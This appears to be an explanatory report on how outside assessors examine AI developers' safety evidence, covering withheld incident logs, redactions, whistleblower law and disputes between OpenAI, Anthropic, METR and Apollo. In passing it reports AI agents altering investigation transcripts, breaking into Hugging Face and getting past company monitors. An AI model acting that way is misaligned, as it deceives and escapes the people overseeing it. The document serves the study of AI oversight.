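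The evidence grade also measures only resistance to tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web pages in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the size limit of the tool that made them. The hashes of those readings were correct but covered only part of each page. They propose that every important record state whether the recording finished, what population it came from, and what the developer excluded and why. Without this, an assessor may use the record only as evidence about the part it covers. With this information, an assessor at OpenAI would have known on the first day that the company had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion.

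### Comparing documents, systems and staff accounts

Assessors can also check documents, systems and staff interviews against one another. Charnock and colleagues argue that talking to staff increases confidence that the developer isn't withholding anything important.

An assessor can use interviews to estimate how much evidence is missing. Suppose a developer's log contains 40 incidents. Without looking at the log, engineers describe 20 incidents, and 15 of these are in it. The log seems to contain about three quarters of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 53. The real number is probably higher, because engineers tend to remember dramatic incidents, which are also the most likely to be logged.

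These checks take staff time and create other problems. Testing live monitors can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, as Charnock and colleagues note. The developer can label the assessor's traffic so that staff ignore the alerts, but then the test no longer shows how staff respond to a real alert. Lawyers may need to remove personal data from documents before the assessor sees them. Sharing board minutes or incident reports also creates a legal risk, because a court might later order their disclosure, as a federal court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

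### Signed statements

Management can sign a statement that the evidence is complete. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested that its transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction. The statement helped rule out redaction as an explanation for the gaps, but OpenAI could sign it truthfully even though agents had altered some of the transcripts.

A signed statement is most useful on points that only the developer can know, such as whether it has listed every system on which its agents run. The statement should name the systems and dates it covers, describe how staff searched for records and list known gaps. A general statement such as "We have provided all relevant information" commits the manager who signs it to very little, because the developer decides what is relevant. The main drawback is the work needed to make the statement true, but prompting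 that work is also the main benefit, because a manager who has to sign for the list has a reason to have someone check it.

### Unannounced checks

A developer that knows when an assessor is coming can clear its backlog of flags or make sure all its monitors are running. The timing options Charnock and colleagues list therefore include unannounced assessments, which begin when the assessor chooses.

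The sampling formula applies to days as well as records. Suppose a developer's monitors are off on one day in ten. If the developer always turns them on for announced visits, the assessor will never find them off on those visits. An unannounced check on a random day has a 10 per cent chance of finding them off, and the assessor needs 29 such checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding them off at least once.

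If an outside team made twenty-nine surprise visits a year, someone would have to escort the assessors each time, and engineers would have to drop their work to answer questions. There are also too few assessors to do this at every large developer. But an assessor who already works inside the company and has access to its systems could check on a random morning which monitors are running, without asking anyone to prepare.

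## What happens when a developer withholds evidence?

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a week. An assessor checking whether the developer's monitors catch misbehaving agents asks for the incident logs from the past six months. The developer refuses, saying the logs are too sensitive to share. If the assessor can only complain, the developer loses very little by refusing, but it loses far more if it can't release the model until it hands the logs over.

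### What the assessor can do alone

The mildest response is for the assessor to finish the work and state the scope limitation. A useful statement identifies the missing records, the developer's reason for refusing and the conclusion affected. For example, the assessor could write that it asked for six months of incident logs, that the developer declined, calling them sensitive, and that it therefore cannot estimate how often agents got past the monitors. If the assessor mentioned only "limited access", readers could not tell whether the gap mattered.

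Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo has the right to disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. So if an engineer described a serious incident and OpenAI withheld the log, readers might learn that something was missing but not what the engineer had said.

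Financial auditors have standard wording for cases where they can't get enough evidence. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, they consider how much the missing evidence could matter.

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Equivalent in the incident-log case |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The missing evidence could hide a material error, but only in a limited area | The logs bear on one of several claims, and the assessor can support the others |
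| Disclaimer | The missing evidence could hide errors that undermine the accounts as a whole | The whole assessment is about monitoring, so the assessor gives no conclusion |
| Adverse | The auditor has the evidence, and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong | The assessor has other evidence that the monitors fail |

If management restricts access to evidence, the auditor first asks it to lift the restriction, then tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

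These opinions are powerful because other people act on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally doesn't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of missing evidence. The company then fails to meet its filing duties and may eventually lose its listing. By contrast, an AI developer can still release a model the day after receiving a disclaimer.

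An assessor could treat a developer's refusal to share its logs as evidence of a serious missed incident. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have had a serious incident that their monitors missed, and 12 of those 20 would refuse to share their logs. If 8 of the other 80 would also refuse, for ordinary reasons of secrecy, then 12 of the 20 refusals would come from developers that had a missed incident. A refusal would therefore raise the probability of such an incident from 20 to 60 per cent. But if 32 of the other 80 would refuse, the probability would rise only to 27 per cent (12 of 44). Nobody knows the real rates, so the assessor should report the refusal separately from any inference it draws.

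Buck describes a dilemma for anyone who scores companies that withhold evidence. If assessors give their best guess, a developer whose results are worse than expected benefits from hiding them. If assessors mark down every gap, the developer can tell its staff that the assessors have no idea what is going on, and staff who have seen the undisclosed evidence may agree. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

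Withdrawing is the strongest step an assessor can take alone, but it gives up whatever access remains. Withdrawal puts pressure on the developer only if the public learns the reason. When an auditor resigns from a listed American company, the company must announce the resignation within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements, and the auditor must write a letter saying whether it agrees with that account. An AI assessor's confidentiality agreement might prevent it from explaining why it left.

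Assessors also have reasons to keep quiet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Even an assessor that takes no payment needs access to do its work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, so an individual who causes trouble might worry about being approved for the next project. An assessor with other work has less to lose. Buck says that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood Research but not threaten its existence.

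Apollo's dispute with OpenAI shows an assessor going public before finishing its assessment. In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the assessment's whole scope. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access and trying to influence decisions during negotiations. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

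Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The scope matters because records from one training run could help Apollo judge whether that run rewarded subversion, but would be of little use in judging whether agents attempted subversion while working inside the company, which Apollo also agreed to test. The nonprofit Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

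### Taking the refusal higher

An assessor can also appeal a refusal to someone who can overrule it. Charnock and colleagues propose starting with a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, the assessor would go to a government body.

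In the incident-log case, the safety executive might solve the problem in an afternoon. If a cautious lawyer had blocked the request, the executive could order a redacted copy. But an executive committed to the release date has a reason to play the matter down. In October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about an example, citing *The New York Times*. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

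A board can overrule executives and delay a release if the assessor can reach it quickly enough. Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. This gap could be crucial when a developer withholds evidence, because the developer can prevent the assessor from finding anything serious and then argue that the assessor has found nothing serious.

A contract could solve this by making a refusal trigger escalation automatically. For example, if the developer did not supply a requested safety record within 48 hours, the request would go to the safety executive, and after another 48 hours to the board. The board would then hear about the incident logs three days before release. Without the timetable, it might first hear about them from the assessor's published report.

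Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors send a government body a tailored, largely unredacted report only in cases such as possible violations of the law or imminent threats to safety. Refusing to share the logs might not qualify in the United States, where no law entitles an assessor to see them before release. The EU's AI Office could demand the logs, but a week is very little time to do so. Charnock and colleagues also warn that developers may be less willing to invite assessors who can report them to the government.

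Courts can compel a company to produce records, but usually long after the decisions those records could have informed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Any incident logs that emerge from the lawsuit will come too late for such decisions.

### Rules that stop the clock

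Merger law in the United States has a way to make withholding documents expensive without anyone having to prove harm first. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The process usually works as follows:

1. The companies file a form with specified documents. An incomplete filing does not start the clock.
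2. They wait 30 days. Most deals can go ahead after that.
3. If the agency reviewing the merger needs more, it issues a "second request" before the 30 days end. The companies then can't complete the merger until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed.
4. If the agency still objects, it must ask a court to block the merger. If it does nothing, the companies may go ahead.

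Companies that complete a merger too early face penalties of more than $50,000 a day. More importantly, each week they withhold documents delays their deal by a week.

In the incident-log case, such a rule would make a release in seven days impossible. If the developer withheld the logs for three weeks before supplying them, the review period would begin in the fourth week. The assessor would not have to persuade anyone that the logs contained something alarming.

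A version for AI would need to clearly list the events that start the process, including internal use as well as release, and the records to file at the start. The review period would need to be long enough to read those records. The European code's 20 business days would be a reasonable starting point. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because delaying them could be more dangerous than releasing them unreviewed.

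Someone must also decide when the evidence is complete. A private assessor probably shouldn't have the final say, since it could then delay a product indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more files. In merger review, the companies certify that they have complied, the agency can dispute this, and a court can settle the dispute. A public authority could play the agency's role for AI, with assessors advising it on what is missing.

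The main objection is that developers release updates far more often than most companies merge. However, American agencies issue second requests for only about 2 per cent of the mergers reported to them. An AI regulator could likewise let most updates through after a short filing and reserve the full procedure for new models and major changes to agents' permissions. It would still need enough qualified staff. If the rules let developers proceed when the period ends, a release will go ahead even if the regulator was too busy to read the filing.

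A draft federal bill would put much more of the burden on the government. Wiblin criticises the draft, which he says Anthropic circulated privately, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. By his account, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a federal court in Washington accepted it. The government would have to establish an imminent risk and explain specifically how the model could cause catastrophic harm, and any order would expire after 45 days. Under such a rule, withholding incident logs could help the developer, because the government might need those logs to get the order.

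### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can pause a review deadline over missing evidence only if they know it is missing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to keep the Boeing 737 MAX out of service until it was satisfied, and it certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving a faulty reading from a single sensor.

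Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a limited addition to an existing system. In 2016 it extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

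A developer might mention an incident to an assessor's engineer in a meeting and later claim that the assessor knew about it. Disclosing the incident in writing to the people responsible for the assessor's conclusion would prevent that argument.

The final report of the House transportation committee, also from 2020, describes evidence that the FAA never received. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also criticised the FAA for delegating much of the certification work to Boeing employees, some of whom did not pass on important information.

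After the first crash, the FAA had better evidence about MCAS and estimated that, if nobody fixed it, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the second crash.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including how systems like MCAS can fail. A comparable rule for AI would require the developer to hand over its incident logs without being asked, so an assessor would not have to know which files to request.

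### Penalties for misleading an assessor

A developer that refuses to show auditors its logs is withholding evidence openly. It is worse to claim falsely that there were no serious incidents, or to remove the worst entries from a log and call it complete. Financial regulation punishes this kind of deception even if the auditor eventually discovers the truth.

SEC Rule 13b2-2 bars directors and officers of a company that files accounts with the SEC from making materially false or misleading statements to its accountants in connection with an audit. They also can't leave out a material fact if the omission makes their statements misleading. Neither they nor anyone acting under their direction may coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor when they know or should know that this could make the company's accounts materially misleading. The SEC can bring civil cases, and prosecutors can bring criminal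 charges for wilful violations.

Section 501 of the UK Companies Act 2006 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor materially misleading, false or deceptive information that the auditor is entitled to require. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. British auditors also have a legal right to the company's books and to explanations from its staff. Failing to answer promptly is a separate offence, unless doing so wasn't reasonably practicable, but the maximum fine is only £1,000.

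If such rules applied to AI assessments, an executive who supplied the doctored log could face prosecution. The American rule would do little about an open refusal, because the executive would not have lied. The British rule would cover a refusal if the assessor had an auditor's right to the logs, but a £1,000 fine would hardly deter a large AI company. Because liability for deception mainly discourages false answers, it works best alongside a rule that stops the clock to discourage refusals.

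California's SB 53 already prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and violations are subject to the fines described earlier. The wording doesn't limit this to public statements, so it might cover some false statements to an assessor. However, the law doesn't create a personal offence like the British one, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

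Personal liability might lead engineers to refuse to answer any question without a lawyer present, which would be a serious loss in a three-week assessment. The British standard of knowledge or recklessness at least protects people who make honest mistakes. An employee who missed some incidents because they searched with a poor keyword, and who explained how they searched, would not be guilty, but one who deleted the embarrassing results might be.

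Such cases can also be hard to win. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation. A jury acquitted one of those pilots the following year. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing at the government's request.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may know what is in the incident logs even if the developer won't share them. But they need to be confident that they won't lose their jobs for talking to an assessor, and events at OpenAI made such confidence harder.

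OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

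Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the most detailed account. In September, a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The company suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Its security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal.

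Greenblatt was also one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to him had been part of Korbak's job. Greenblatt had separately campaigned against AI designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni was pursuing the same cause inside OpenAI. This overlap may explain why the two sides describe the same contacts so differently.

OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

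The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

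Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

No court, regulator or independent investigator has published a finding that settles the dispute. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI announced further work with METR in November.

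The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to outside organisations even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do so. Staff who don't know the company's reasons can't tell which conversations are safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. This would help honest employees whichever account of the dismissals is right. The rules could name approved channels, list the subjects that staff may discuss with each assessor, and promise not to punish anyone for a conversation within those limits.

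### What whistleblower law covers

Suppose an engineer at the invented developer has read the incident logs and thinks the release is dangerous. Whether the law protects her if she speaks up depends on her job, what the logs show and whom she tells.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Logs of agents evading monitors might not meet this test if nobody could show how the evasion would lead to harm on that scale.

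The engineer can safely report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. If the engineer is dismissed and shows that her report contributed to the decision, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

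The Act protects an employee who tells the attorney general what is in the logs, but not one who tells a private assessor such as METR or Apollo. California's general whistleblower law has a similar gap. It protects reports of suspected legal violations to government bodies and to people inside the company who can deal with them.

This makes SB 53 poorly suited to Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with outside organisations. It could still help employees who were dismissed partly for raising the same concerns with their managers, if the concerns were serious enough. The Act doesn't appear to protect an assessor's staff either, because they don't work for the developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessment contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights and protect assessors from retaliation by the developer or their own organisation.

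The EU's Whistleblower Directive offers a partial solution. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it lets companies use a third party to run their internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint an assessor to run this channel, and an employee who used it to report a suspected breach could then qualify for protection. California could go further by adding registered assessors to the list of people employees may safely tell, but only for information relevant to the assessment. The engineer could then tell the assessor about the logs before the release, although the assessor would still need permission to use what she said.

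## Is the process fair to developers, assessors and the public?

Showing evidence to outsiders exposes developers to leaks, lawsuits and bad publicity. Assessors need the cooperation of the companies they examine, and the public has to trust conclusions drawn from evidence it can't see. Solving one party's problem often makes things worse for another. For example, if a developer protects a trade secret by cutting a paragraph from an assessor's report, readers lose the information it contained.

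### Trade secrets and security

An assessor who changes jobs could take a developer's secrets to a competitor, and one with poor security could lose them to a criminal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, compromised credentials and access that lasts too long. Google supported the work, but the danger is real. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

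Bringing assessors on site removes some of this risk, because they don't need to send credentials or files over the internet. Charnock and colleagues describe how European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. In patent cases, they write, experts inspect source code on the owner's computers and take no copies. OpenAI took similar precautions when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitors. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany the two visitors, who used company devices that never left the building.

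Supervision can also interfere with the assessment. If an escort is listening, an engineer is less likely to admit that nobody reads the flags raised on weekends. A developer could have the escort watch the equipment but leave the room during interviews, which would satisfy METR's request for private conversations with staff.

Cooling-off periods could keep assessors from moving straight to a rival developer. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI assessors, and point out that these could make an assessor less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. But California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a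 cooling-off period there might need its own legislation, as it did for bank examiners.

### Lawsuits and the Capital One report

An assessor's report on a developer's failures would be very useful to someone suing the developer. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, whose 2019 data breach affected about 100 million people in the United States. The security firm Mandiant investigated the breach for the bank's lawyers. When customers sued, the bank argued that it could keep Mandiant's report confidential because the firm had written it in preparation for litigation. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the court concluded that Mandiant would have written a similar report without any lawsuit.

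An AI developer would probably have even more trouble making Capital One's argument, because a safety assessment is meant to inform the developer's decisions. Signing a contract with investigators before anything goes wrong lets them start sooner, but it also makes their report look more like an ordinary business document.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts require the assessor to tell the developer about any demand for its records, unless the law forbids this, and to ask the court to limit who can read them. This protects trade secrets without hiding the facts from the court. Legislators could go further and make assessments inadmissible, but that seems unfair to victims. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems, for example, that company would have a good claim to see what assessors had told the developer about its monitors.

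### Exposure of volunteers

As long as assessments are voluntary, developers that agree to them take risks that others avoid. Anthropic let METR investigate how fast it was improving its models, and METR published its findings in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A competitor might be moving just as fast, but journalists and investors have no equivalent report about it to discuss. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage developers from taking part or lead them to offer less access.

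A mandate would largely solve this problem by exposing every large developer to the same scrutiny. Until then, assessors can examine several companies at once, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. Charnock and colleagues also think developers have to accept some of the risk, because an assessment provides no assurance if it can't uncover wrongdoing.

A much more generous option is a clause that lets the developer withdraw before the assessor publishes. This would make it easier to recruit nervous developers, but it would also let them block unfavorable reports. Suppose ten developers commission assessments and the three with the worst results withdraw. The seven published reports would then make the industry look safer than it is. If a contract includes such a clause, it should at least let the assessor announce that the developer withdrew.

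### The developer's right to answer

An assessor can misread a log or mistake a test system for a live one, so the developer should be able to correct errors before publication. Charnock and colleagues would also let the developer publish a response to any remaining disagreement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's report the day it came out, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

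Redactions can make such exchanges unequal. A developer could redact a figure from the report and then cite that figure in its reply, while the assessor was still barred by confidentiality from discussing it. A contract could prevent this by letting the assessor discuss any redacted information that the developer has used publicly in its defence.

Before the European Commission can fine a company over a general-purpose AI model under Article 101 of the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. Article 94 also gives these companies the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules for products. Those rules require the authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least 10 working days for a response before it acts. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

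The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to see one's own file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. If the Commission proposed to fine the invented developer for leaving serious test failures out of its model report, the developer could ask for the evidence, including any findings by experts the AI Office had appointed, and argue that the failures came from a broken test. If some of the evidence came from a competitor, the developer might receive a redacted copy. It could also challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

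These rights protect the company that faces the penalty, and don't entitle assessors or the public to see the file. A private assessor can't fine anyone, so a simpler procedure seems fair. The developer could have a few working days to point out factual errors and secrets, and the assessor would then decide whether to change the conclusions. A longer review might delay the report until after the decision it was meant to inform.

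### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. METR can afford to lose a client because it relies on donations instead of fees, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before its August 2026 funding update. But it can't buy access to a developer's records. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies also provide access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A dispute over one report could therefore disrupt METR's other work.

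Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That removes an obvious incentive, but evaluators still want to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

There is good experimental evidence from another field that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

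The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model is deceptive. Random assignment would also be difficult in AI, where perhaps two or three organisations can do a particular job. But a public body could still choose among the qualified assessors and pay them from a levy on large developers. If the company also had to give the chosen assessor access, the assessor would have less reason to please the company.

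### Who controls the text?

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

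Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

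These replies leave the companies with considerable control. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can remove most of the evidence without asking to approve the text.

After Reuters reported on the talks, METR set out its own terms on 14 October in an approach to risk assessment. Under these terms, METR could disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The following day, Anthropic announced that it could not veto the findings of METR's resident team. According to CNA, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover.

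Earlier contracts varied widely. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed the redactions on LessWrong. The redacted material included details of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and Sato wrote that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone. By contrast, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions to their public summary on OpenAI's monitoring, although OpenAI received a 61-page report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

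| Assessment | Developer's control over publication | What the assessor may disclose about redactions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | Summary published |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment case, October 2026 | Could veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic made none | No redactions |
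| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | Whether it did so, and whether the findings depended on it | Most of the most informative evidence removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | May request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Two reports promised |

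Anthropic made no redactions to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, over which it had a veto, but redacted the November assessment extensively, even though it had less power there. The difference in subject matter probably explains this. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the assessment drew on detailed data about how Anthropic trains its models.

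Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but nothing may be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. That limit is useful, but many facts are both unfavourable and confidential. For example, a log of an attack that a monitor missed might also help other attackers evade the monitor. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but the published terms don't mention anyone who could settle a dispute.

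OpenAI must attest to what its staff say unless Apollo can confirm it independently. This protects the company from a careless remark by someone who misunderstood the question, and it does little harm if Apollo can check the remark against records. But if several researchers say they expect the company's alignment methods to fail within a year, there may be no record to check, and OpenAI would have to attest to an opinion that embarrasses it.

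Assessors may also soften their own text. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. They still stood by the findings. A list of redactions would not show this influence, because it covers only what the developer removed.

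### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The public's complaint is easiest to understand from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the work further, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

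METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also supplied forecasts for future models and its own analyses of the acceleration, according to METR's text, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German.

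METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices produced estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR also considered the interviews and other internal evidence, and judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and the METR staff who worked on it did not all agree.

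METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. If AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration, the figure would be 1.5. AI's share matters for forecasts because its contribution may grow as the models improve, while the effect of hiring more researchers, for instance, may not.

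Staff opinion was hard to use for this purpose. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR put the overall speedup at about two times. People may overestimate their own gains, and faster coding doesn't help much if an experiment still has to run for a week.

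### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR wrote in the public version. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets.

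In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz complained that the redactions covered Anthropic's bottlenecks. METR had looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck. It also wrote that its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers don't know what changed METR's view, or whether another document might have changed it again.

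Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

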